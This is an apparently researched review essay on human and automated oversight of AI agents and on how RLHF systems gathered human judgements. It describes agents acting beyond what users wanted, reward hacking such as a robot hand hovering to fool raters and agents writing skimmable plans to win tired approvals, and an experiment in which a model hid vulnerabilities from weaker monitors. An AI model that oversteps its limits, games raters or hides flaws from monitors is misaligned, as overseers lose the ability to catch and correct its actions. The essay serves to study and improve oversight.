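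Reviewers grow less attentive when nearly every request for approval is harmless. This is called approval fatigue, and the best evidence for it comes from Anthropic's data on its own users and paid testers, discussed below.

The concern about skill goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge, who described an "irony of automation" in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are less prepared when they have to take over. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite a study of deskilling among doctors who used AI in colonoscopies, and another that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. Neither is strong evidence about people who oversee agents. The colonoscopy study was observational, so it cannot rule out other causes, and writing an essay is quite different from checking someone else's work.

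*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* cites more relevant experiments, in which Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned developers to learn a new programming library with or without AI. Using AI impaired their understanding of the library and their ability to read and debug code. This shows that AI can prevent people from acquiring a skill, but not that it makes experts lose skills.

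An overseer can easily stop an action if the agent waits for permission. Otherwise, the agent may delete a file or make a payment before anyone reacts. Someone who has been watching passively also needs time to work out what is happening.

Careless approvals could also make future agents harder to oversee. If developers treat approval as a sign of success and train agents on it, the agents may learn to write confident, easily skimmed plans that tired people accept. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi raise this as a risk but do not demonstrate it. It would be a form of reward hacking, and models trained on human ratings have already learned to exploit raters' mistakes.

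### How often people catch a dangerous request

Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day and one in 1,000 is harmful, so a harmful request arrives every five days on average. A person who catches 90% of them misses one every 50 days, compared with one every 10 days for a person who catches 50%.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a much lower detection rate. Claude Code is a coding agent that used to ask users for permission before most actions. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers rejected it. At that rate, users in the example above would miss a harmful request about every six days. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, which would mean one miss about every 45 days.

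Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but testers who got through 50 requests before the swap may have been less careful from the start. The testers also had no projects of their own at risk, so real users may do better. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, because it was explaining why it would replace most approvals with the classifier.

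The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so using both would have raised detection from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission requests, and suggests that many click reflexively. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of this, because a perfect reviewer in the example would approve 99.9%. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, but that may be because they want something different, not because they examine plans more carefully than permission requests.

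Many users turn approvals off. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. According to Blockchain News, an earlier Anthropic study found that new users let Claude Code act without approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users who had completed 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may be replacing approval with interruption, which is reasonable if they notice problems in time, but these figures don't show whether they do. The Greek Courier's repost of the study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), includes the caveat that some of the change may come from users adjusting the default settings to their preferences.

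Since August 2026, the classifier has been the default for new sessions on most of Claude Code's paid plans. It hands control back to the user after blocking three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use those explanations to get an action approved.

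An earlier version let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of these misses, it identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. It also blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At 200 requests a day, that is about five false alarms for every harmful request it blocks.

Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. This is sensible, but it leaves people with the rare, difficult cases after taking away the routine ones, which is what Bainbridge warned about.

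### Proposals for better approvals

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi offer six groups of remedies:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | People record their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation |
| Decision design | The agent asks only about consequential actions and presents related ones together |
| Behavioural monitoring | Managers plant known errors and track whether reviewers catch them |
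| Training | People regularly do the task without AI |
| Workload | Reviewers take breaks, rotate between tasks and share long shifts |
| Role design | Reviewers have the right expertise and gain nothing from approving |

Decision design looks especially promising. If software could safely clear 180 of the 200 daily requests, a person could spend ten times as long on each of the remaining 20, and one in 100 of the requests they reviewed would be harmful instead of one in 1,000.

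Planted errors, or canaries, would show whether this worked. A company would have to wait about 100 days to see how a reviewer handled 20 real harmful requests, but it could plant 20 in a month. Anthropic's experiment used the same idea. However, canaries are a form of workplace surveillance, and reviewers may learn to recognize them without getting better at spotting real problems.

Much of this advice comes from research on other kinds of automation, and there is little evidence yet of how well it works for agents. Users may also resist it, since people often dislike designs that make them think harder. One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi reply that agents act, whereas search engines only return results. This difference makes mistakes more serious, but it doesn't show that people won't adapt.

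### When an agent should ask

In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) study how an agent could learn when to ask for help. At each step, the agent either acts alone or asks, while a person either trusts it or oversees it. The person can change the action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks and the person oversees. Otherwise, the proposed action goes ahead. If the agent doesn't ask about the ibuprofen, nobody can stop the order, so safety depends on giving the agent a reason to ask.

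The main theorem is that if the agent benefits from acting without asking at some step, the person does not lose by it. This requires two conditions:

- The game has a shared quantity Φ, called a potential. When either player changes strategy, that player's own expected reward changes by exactly as much as Φ does.
- The person's expected reward is Φ plus a term that depends only on the agent's strategy, and this term does not fall when the agent stops asking. In other words, being asked is not a benefit in itself.

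If the agent gains 2 by acting without asking, Φ rises by 2. The other part of the person's reward does not fall, so the person also gains at least 2.

The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the agent and the person the same reward. In one experiment, Overman and Bayati subtracted 50 from this reward for an unsafe action, 0.1 when the agent asked and 0.1 when the person oversaw. If oversight always prevents the harm, asking at a single step is worthwhile when the chance of harm is above 0.2/50, or 0.4%. If all 200 daily requests carried the same risk of one in 1,000, the agent would do best never to ask. The agent therefore has to recognize which requests are riskier than usual.

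When the agent and its overseer share a reward, the theorem is true almost by definition, because the agent cannot gain at the overseer's expense. The difficulty is giving the agent the same goals as the overseer. Overman and Bayati also consider rewards that each differ from a shared one by up to κ. The overseer can then lose at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on each step relative to the one before. With γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.1, this limit is 40, which is nearly as bad as an unsafe action.

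In a simulation, researchers placed lava on a grid after an agent had learned a route across it. The overseer could only substitute a random safe move. Unsafe moves fell from about 15% to zero, and the agent and overseer learned to ask and oversee about 28% of the time. In a second test, two language models played the agent and the person in 144 scenarios, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. They learned to coordinate at the risky steps. Neither test involved people or modeled overseer fatigue.

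### Adjusting an agent's caution

In May 2026, the same researchers proposed a way to make an agent more cautious after it does harm. The method that Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, describe works as follows:

1. The agent proposes several actions and gives each a usefulness score *U*. One of them is a safe default, such as referring the order to a pharmacist.
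2. Several overseers, which can be weaker AI models, score every action. An action's penalty Δ is the sum of the differences between their scores for it and their scores for the default.
3. The system takes the action with the highest *U* − λΔ, where λ is the level of caution.
4. After learning whether the action did harm, the system adds η(ℓ − α) to λ. Here ℓ is 1 for harm and 0 otherwise, α is the target rate of harm, and η controls the size of the adjustment.

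With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, one harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and one harmless action lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions cancel out one harmful action, so caution stays level when one action in 20 is harmful. If harm is more frequent, caution rises until the system chooses the default more often.

After *n* actions, the average rate of harm is guaranteed to be at most

α + ((λ_max − λ_start)/η + 1) / *n*

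where λ_max is a level of caution at which the system always chooses the default. If λ starts at 0 and λ_max is 1.5, the rate after 300 actions is at most two percentage points above the target. This holds even if an adversary chooses the situations, but it requires a default that never does harm and someone to find out whether each action did. The overseers must also score every other action at least slightly differently from the default.

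The guarantee holds even if the overseers' scores are uninformative. In that case, the system keeps harm down by choosing the default more often, so it does less useful work.

The researchers tested this on 300 real software problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each problem. The most thorough patch had a 50% chance of containing a vulnerability that the researchers had told the model to hide. Ten overseers, all instances of a weaker model, scored the patches.

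| Method | Vulnerable patches deployed | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default patch | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| 5% target | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| 10% target | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| 25% target | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the most thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method tracked its targets well, but the overseers contributed little. Using the most thorough patch on a random 9% of the problems, and the default on the rest, would also have deployed about 5% vulnerable patches and solved about 13.5% of the problems. With the 5% target, the method solved only about two more problems out of 300 than this random choice. Its main advantage over random choice is that nobody has to know in advance how often the patches are vulnerable. When the researchers raised the chance of a hidden vulnerability from 20% to 80% partway through another test, the rate of vulnerable patches deployed stayed within about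 two points of the target.

Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is poorly suited to rare catastrophes. If one order in 1,000 is harmful, a 5% target will almost never make the agent more cautious. The method also requires learning whether each action did harm, which is demanding. A company that can reliably detect a vulnerability just after deploying a patch could probably run the same check beforehand.

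### Three months of reviewing conversations

Auditing removes the time pressure, but people still have to stay interested. Faas and colleagues followed eight university tutors who oversaw an AI learning assistant for a statistics course. The assistant had 2,493 interactions with 159 students. Each tutor was supposed to review at least five conversations a week and comment on how the assistant should have behaved.

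The workload was manageable, but the tutors found the reviews repetitive and did not know whether their comments had any effect. One tutor described the work as "like a chore". The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the comments before letting them affect students, so the assistant changed only once, in week nine, when the researchers turned recurring comments into instructions to explain less context and give hints that revealed less.

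The researchers introduced this change together with five new features, which let tutors filter conversations, save them for later, share them with colleagues, message students, and receive feedback on their own comments. Tutors most valued sharing conversations and the filter, which let them choose more interesting ones. They remained unsure whether their work mattered, and a better interface could not resolve that while their comments rarely changed the assistant.

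The tutors also lacked a common standard. One noticed they had criticized something in one conversation and taken the opposite view in another. An interface can show such contradictions, but someone responsible for the course has to decide how much help the assistant should give.

Eight tutors at one university are too few for firm conclusions, and they used the new features for only about three weeks. The study examined how the tutors experienced the work but did not measure how many of the assistant's mistakes they caught.

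### Testing whether people understand the work

When agents write most of a company's code, an audit of the code may not reveal whether anyone there understands it. *Comprehension Audits* proposes testing the people responsible, much like an oral exam for a thesis. The audit would work as follows:

1. Independent auditors choose a piece of AI research or engineering and study it.
2. They call in the people responsible at short notice, so that there is little time to cram.
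3. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, those people explain the design, the code's behaviour and the main results. They can use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions.
4. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. At least one person has to understand each important part, but nobody has to explain the inner workings of a neural network.

A failure would pause every release that depends on the work until the team fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the unit would lose its authority to release anything, and the company would have to withdraw affected releases.

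If a share *f* of all projects would fail, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. Reaching a 99% chance takes 17 audits if *f* = 25% and 90 if *f* = 5%. But finding one failure is weak evidence of how common failures are, because one failure in 17 audits is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to nearly 30%.

The paper analyses open-source AI projects to show that human review is under strain. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median increase in code submitted by regular contributors was 183%. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of their earlier level on code with no detected AI use, and to 36% on code with signs of it. This suggests that reviewers paid less attention to each line, but not necessarily that they reviewed less overall. If the amount of code nearly tripled and comments per line roughly halved, reviewers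 may have written more comments in total.

No company has yet tried comprehension audits. Auditors who depend on a company for money or access might also hesitate to fail it, so the paper recommends external supervision and, ideally, rules that stop companies from choosing their own auditors. Even an honest pass would not establish that the work is safe, since people can understand a program well and still overlook a flaw. But they are unlikely to find a flaw in a program they don't understand.

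### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use (reproduced in INNOQ's *Article 14*). High-risk systems include many used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, so an ordinary coding agent would not usually be covered.

The people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits and monitor how it operates. According to the text on activeMind.legal, they must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. They must be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. Organizations that use the systems must give overseers the necessary training, authority and support.

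Two qualified people must separately confirm a match from certain biometric identification systems before anyone acts on it, according to DATUREX. EU or national law can make exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The second check adds less if the same close resemblance misleads both people.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them. According to Leaseurope, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products. Article 14 does not specify what share of errors an overseer must catch, so a company that wants to know whether its oversight is effective must choose a standard and test its reviewers against it.

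## How complete systems have combined the parts

Builders of a complete system for learning from human judgements have to decide why those judgements should be good enough, how the policy learns from them, who gives them and what those people see. One decision often limits the others.

Five examples show how systems have combined these parts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing agents by having people compare short video clips. At OpenAI, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to summaries of whole novels, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used it to make InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*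 (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) gave raters of DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow written rules and quotations from the web. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, February 2026) proposed asking users many small questions before an AI system starts work.

| System | Theory of oversight | Learning method | Whose judgements | Screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video clips (2017) | People can recognize behaviour they cannot demonstrate or define | Reward model, then reinforcement learning | Contractors and some of the researchers; 700 comparisons per robot task, 5,500 per Atari game | Two clips of 1–2 seconds |
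| Book summaries (2021) | People who can judge each part can supervise the whole | Imitation of human summaries, then RLHF | Trained, hourly paid raters; about 100,000 written summaries and comparisons | One passage, or a set of shorter summaries, with candidate summaries of it |
| InstructGPT (2022) | Screened raters can tell which answer is better | Imitation of human answers, then RLHF | About 40 contractors; rankings for about 33,000 prompts | A list of 4–9 answers to rank |
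| Sparrow (2022) | Raters judge better with narrow rules and with evidence | Separate reward models for preferences and rules, then reinforcement learning and best-of-8 sampling | Paid raters | Several replies, some with web quotations; in another task, one rule to make the chatbot break |
| Scalable Interactive Oversight (2026) | People can answer small questions about work they could not specify or check | Reinforcement learning on how often users say they don't care | Mostly AI models playing users; one real person on 10 cases | Multiple-choice and ranking questions |

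### Comparing clips of one or two seconds

Christiano and colleagues gave contractors a short description of each task and showed them two clips side by side. The contractors chose the clip in which better things happened, or pressed a key for "tie" or "can't tell". Each choice typically took three to five seconds. The algorithm treated the value of a clip as the sum of the rewards at each moment in it, so a reward model could learn from the choices.

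The simulated robots trained with 700 comparisons per task did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed. The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips in less than an hour, using about 900 of their own comparisons. Each result with human raters comes from a single training run, so we can't tell how much luck contributed.

The algorithm made one allowance for human error. It assumed that raters choose at random 10% of the time, however obvious the right choice is. The predicted probability that a rater prefers clip A is then

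0.9 · σ(gap) + 0.05

which never exceeds 95%. If a rater presses the wrong key when the gap is 10, the loss is about 3 instead of 10, so one slip does much less damage to the reward model. (Metz and colleagues describe the 10% as errors that the simulated raters made, but the simulated raters in this paper made none.)

This allowance does not help with mistakes that most raters make in the same direction. The robot hand that fooled evaluators by hovering between the camera and a ball came from this project. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) explains that the researchers stopped the trick by adding thick white lines to the screen, which made depth easier to judge. This was much simpler than modelling the raters' false belief, as Lang and Forré later proposed, but someone had to notice the trick first.

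Showing raters video also affected what the researchers could measure. The usual reward for these robot tasks includes a penalty for large torques, the turning forces at the joints. Raters cannot see torques in a video, so Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty. The robots' good scores therefore don't measure how well they avoided large torques, which was part of the original task.

Raters needed a moment to understand any clip, so very short clips wasted their time, while longer clips gave the reward model less information per second of video. The researchers compromised on the shortest clips for which judging time grew in proportion to length. These may have been too short for Q\*bert, a game in which the player changes the colour of blocks. Agents trained on human choices never got past the first level, although agents trained on error-free simulated choices eventually did well.

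Raters also had to keep giving feedback throughout training. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the rallies never ended. On one robot task, progress was irregular because a single contractor did not keep to the usual schedule.

### Judging summaries without reading the book

Raters took over 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarize it. Wu and colleagues avoided most of this work by dividing the task, a simple version of iterated amplification:

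1. Software cuts the book into about 200 passages of roughly 500 words.
2. The model summarizes each passage, using its summaries of earlier passages as context.
3. The model summarizes groups of 10 to 13 of these summaries, then summarizes the results, until one summary covers the whole book. This usually takes four rounds in total.

Raters wrote example summaries and compared the model's attempts. Writing a summary of a single passage took about six and a half minutes, including reading time. A comparison took less than two minutes, because raters usually compared three summaries of the same passage in one sitting. The project used about 100,000 written summaries and comparisons, and the researchers thank 42 raters by name. The researchers estimate that raters could have summarized at most 2,000 whole books in the same number of hours.

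To test the system, two raters read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. The best model scored 6 on just over 5% of its summaries and 5 on just over 15%. Its summaries often read like lists of events and were on average much worse than the human ones.

Because the work was divided, raters compared each summary only with the text the model had received, which in later rounds was itself a set of summaries. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that he is inviting her to dance, but the model saw only the passage and wrote that he was proposing marriage. A rater who saw only the passage might well have approved this summary. In the next round, raters would judge accuracy against the false summary, so a rater following the instructions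 would have to mark down a summary that correctly mentioned a dance.

Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let raters consult the original text, but one obstacle was that their models could process only 2,048 tokens (word fragments) at a time. In an early phase, raters worked through consecutive passages, so they knew more of the story than the model did. The researchers list this among their mistakes because people and model were no longer doing the same task. The raters' judgements were probably better informed, but they relied on context the model didn't have.

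Errors also accumulate over the rounds. If an important event has a 90% chance of being kept accurately in each round, it has only a 66% chance of being kept accurately through four. Raters agreed less when the summaries they worked from were incoherent, so their judgements were probably least reliable in the later rounds, which produced the final summary.

Training on all the rounds should have helped with this, but it did no better than training on the opening part of each book. The last and most heavily trained version of the largest model was worse than the one before it. The researchers did not find out why and could not rule out a bug.

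### Turning one ranking into 36 comparisons

InstructGPT started from GPT-3, a model that OpenAI had trained only to predict text. Ouyang and colleagues tested applicants on how well they recognized sensitive and harmful content and how often they agreed with the researchers, then hired about 40 of them as contractors. The contractors wrote example answers, then ranked the model's answers to about 33,000 prompts, most of them from OpenAI's customers.

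Ranking *K* answers settles every pair among them, which gives

*K*(*K* − 1) / 2

comparisons. Four answers give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. If there were no ties, the 33,000 rankings would supply between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons.

These comparisons are not independent, because a rater who ranks A above B and B above C has also ranked A above C. Nine answers have 362,880 possible orders, so a ranking contains at most log₂(362,880), or about 18.5, bits of information. That is roughly half of the 36 bits that 36 independent choices could provide.

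When the researchers first shuffled all the comparisons together, each answer in a ranking of nine appeared in eight separate comparisons, and the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. They solved the problem by processing all the comparisons from one prompt together. They also divided the loss by the number of comparisons, so a ranking of nine answers counts as much as a ranking of four instead of six times as much. Processing the comparisons together also saves computation, because the reward model scores each answer only once.

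Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers 85% of the time over those of the equally large GPT-3. They even preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

Some of InstructGPT's faults came from the instructions given to its raters. These asked raters to reward humility about uncertain matters, which the researchers suspect is why the model hedged so much. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. Raters also prioritized helpfulness during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. The reward model therefore learned a different standard from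 the one used in the evaluation, and InstructGPT followed most harmful instructions.

Other problems arose because raters lacked information. Early in the project, the researchers asked them whether each answer was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because raters had to guess how a customer would use the text. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the answer would be inappropriate for a customer assistant to give.

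To save money, usually only one contractor ranked the answers to a prompt, so the reward model could not learn which choices raters would disagree on. Raters agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time. A second group, who had not taken the hiring test and supplied no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time and also strongly preferred InstructGPT. This is some evidence that the model had not just learned the tastes of the first group's 40 people, but both groups came from the same suppliers.

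### Giving raters rules and evidence

Sparrow's designers tried to make judgements easier by dividing good behaviour into 23 short rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice", and by putting evidence beside factual answers.

In one task, raters saw a single rule and tried to make the chatbot break it, then reported whether it had. In another, they chose the best of several replies. Some replies included a quotation of up to about 500 characters from the web, and raters had to say whether each of these replies was plausible and whether the quotation supported it.

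Glaese and colleagues tested the rules on 1,078 conversations. In about half, raters tried to break a particular rule, and in the rest they tried to elicit anything harmful. Other raters then judged the conversations, and they agreed more about specific rules (0.53, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) than about harm in general (0.37). A reward model that received the text of each rule and was trained on half the data also detected violations better than a general harm detector trained on all of it. But asking about harm in general revealed at least 19 conversations with harms that no rule covered.

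When raters tried to make the finished Sparrow break a specific rule, it did so in 8% of conversations. When it gave evidence for a factual reply, raters judged the reply plausible and supported by the evidence 78% of the time.

A supported answer can still be false, because the raters did not check it against other sources. Sparrow searched the whole web, including forums, and often found convincing text to support medical or financial answers. If it quoted a forum post stating that ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin, a rater could correctly mark the dangerous answer as supported. This may be one reason training failed to reduce violations of the rule against medical advice. In the Google fact-checking study, quotations helped beginners, but those raters were judging whether a sentence was true and could search the web themselves.

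The two kinds of judgement could also conflict. Many of the people who chose the best replies had never done the rule task, so they may have unknowingly rewarded replies that broke a rule. When Sparrow selects from eight candidate replies, it combines the two reward models' outputs:

score = σ(preference score − average preference score) × (geometric mean of the probabilities that the reply follows each rule)

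Suppose one reply has an average preference score and a 99% chance of following each of the 23 rules. A second reply has a 90% chance of breaking one rule and a 99% chance of following each of the others. The geometric mean of these probabilities of following the rules is 0.99 for the first reply and 0.90 for the second. The second reply therefore wins if raters would prefer it to the first just over 55% of the time, even though it probably breaks a rule. Adding more rules would make each one count for even less.

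Protecting the raters also limited what the model could learn. The researchers rightly collected less data on distressing subjects and let raters skip them, but this left the model with the fewest examples of some of the worst behaviour. Training did not improve the model's compliance with some rules, including those against stereotypes and insults, and all of these were among the rules with less data.

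People who saw one conversation at a time could not notice some faults, because finding them required comparing many replies. For example, a chatbot might rarely mention women when asked about notable scientists, yet break no rule in any single reply. Stereotyping was another such fault. On ambiguous questions about people from different groups, a measure of it rose from 0.05 to 0.10 after training, on a scale where 0 is balanced and 1 means always choosing the stereotype.

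### Asking users before the work begins

Zhou and colleagues use people's judgements to decide what a model should build, whereas the other four systems ask people to judge what a model has already produced. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a person with no technical training who asks an AI system for a website in one sentence. This person cannot write a full specification or check thousands of lines of code, but can probably answer a question such as whether alerts should be frequent or rare.

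The system starts with a tree of topics, including core functions, business rules and page design. At each branch it asks the user to choose or rank a few options. The user can also answer "don't care" or "don't know". The system summarizes the answers, revises the rest of the tree to fit them, and finally writes a requirements document for a coding agent to follow.

The test used 37 cases. For each one, a language model wrote a detailed specification of a real website, and this specification served as the user's hidden wishes. A second model, DeepSeek-R1, played the user and answered questions according to the specification. An AI judge then measured what share of the specified requirements appeared in the finished document.

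The paper's headline result is a 54% improvement in alignment. It comes from the tests in which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the document. The share of requirements met was 0.359 after an ordinary conversation with the simulated user and 0.554 with the tree of questions:

(0.554 − 0.359) / 0.359 = 0.54

The gain is therefore 19.5 percentage points, and the document still missed nearly half of the requirements. The 54% is also the largest of several results:

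| Model writing the document | No questions | Ordinary conversation | Tree of questions | Relative gain over conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 | 54% |
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 | 9% |

Gemini did worse after an ordinary conversation than when a coding tool wrote the document without asking any questions. The tree of questions improved the score by 19% compared with that tool.

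The 54% gain is also hard to reconcile with the paper's scores for the five parts of the document. Their simple averages are 0.403 and 0.528, a gain of 31%. No fixed weighting of the parts produces both reported totals, though weights that varied from case to case might. The tree of questions probably helps, since it had the best total with all three models, but 54% is not a reliable estimate of how much.

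Simulated users may also be easier to question than real ones. On 272 test questions, DeepSeek-R1 gave the same answer as people 68% of the time, close to the 72% rate at which people agreed with each other. But the simulated user always had a complete specification to consult, unlike a real person with a vague idea for a website. The only test of the whole process with a real user involved one hired non-expert and ten cases, and the score rose as this person answered more questions.

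One of those cases, which involved a tool for monitoring how fast websites load, shows how the screen limited the user. In one set of three questions, the user accepted the recommended option twice and made one real choice. The finished document left out two interfaces that the hidden specification required, one for other programs and a command line for technical staff. People can choose only from the options the system offers, and they won't ask for features they don't know exist.

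The researchers also trained the model that asks the questions. The simplest reward penalized it for the share of answers that were "don't care", which can be calculated without an expert or a finished document. With Gemini writing the document, training with this penalty raised the share of requirements met from 0.527 to 0.536, and adding a reward based on the hidden specification raised it to 0.559. All the users in training were simulated.

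The gain from the users' answers alone is so small that it only weakly supports the claim that non-experts can train such a system just by using it. The reward also encourages the model to avoid dull but important subjects. A user planning a recipe website may not care how it stores passwords, so the model would avoid a penalty by never bringing it up. In the same test, scores fell on two of the three parts of the document that the training had not covered, including the part on security and other technical requirements. Zhou and colleagues do not recommend the method for safety-critical work.

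### What frontier developers report now

*Comprehension Audits*, from October 2026, collects what leading companies have reported about their own use and supervision of AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Anthropic also reports that its model Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work as of August 2026. "Led" means Claude completed most of a task from a general request, while a person supervised, redirected it and approved the result.

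Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, places Anthropic on step 3 of his scale of AI adoption. At this step, automatic reviewers check the agents' output, the company controls what goes into the agents, and people intervene only for exceptions. At step 4, which Anthropic is working towards, Claude would start most of the agents itself, and people would set the aims for hundreds or thousands of them.

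Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore", though one person's remark does not establish company policy. OpenAI publishes figures on how often its agents succeed and how often people have to intervene, for tasks of different lengths. A low intervention rate could mean that the agents are doing well or that nobody is looking closely. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said what figures would make it slow down.

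The companies train their models with descendants of the InstructGPT method that add AI raters, rubrics and automatic checks. For deployed agents, Anthropic now relies mostly on an automatic classifier instead of permission requests. The companies have made public their learning methods and, in part, whose judgements count. They have said much less about the interfaces people use to give those judgements, or why they think the judgements are accurate enough.

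*Comprehension Audits* says in one sentence that no frontier company has documented using scalable oversight protocols in production, but the paper is about another topic and doesn't describe a systematic search. Companies also keep much of their training secret, so the lack of documentation is only moderate evidence that they don't use such protocols.

Still, InstructGPT shows that a company can describe the oversight behind a commercial model in detail, including how many contractors it used and how many answers they ranked. Companies have also published favourable research on these protocols, including Google DeepMind's experiment with debate training in August 2026. A company that relied on debate for a released model would have good reason to mention it when arguing that the model was safe. So probably no frontier company yet relies on debate or iterated amplification as a complete procedure,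 though some may use parts of one, such as AI-written critiques, without announcing it.

Whether automatic review counts as scalable oversight depends on how its results are used. OpenAI's CriticGPT pointed out possible bugs to a person, who then judged the code. At step 3 of Cherny's scale, an automatic reviewer decides which work a person sees. If it passes a flawed change, nobody has to look at that change, just as nobody checks an AI rater's confident verdicts under routing.
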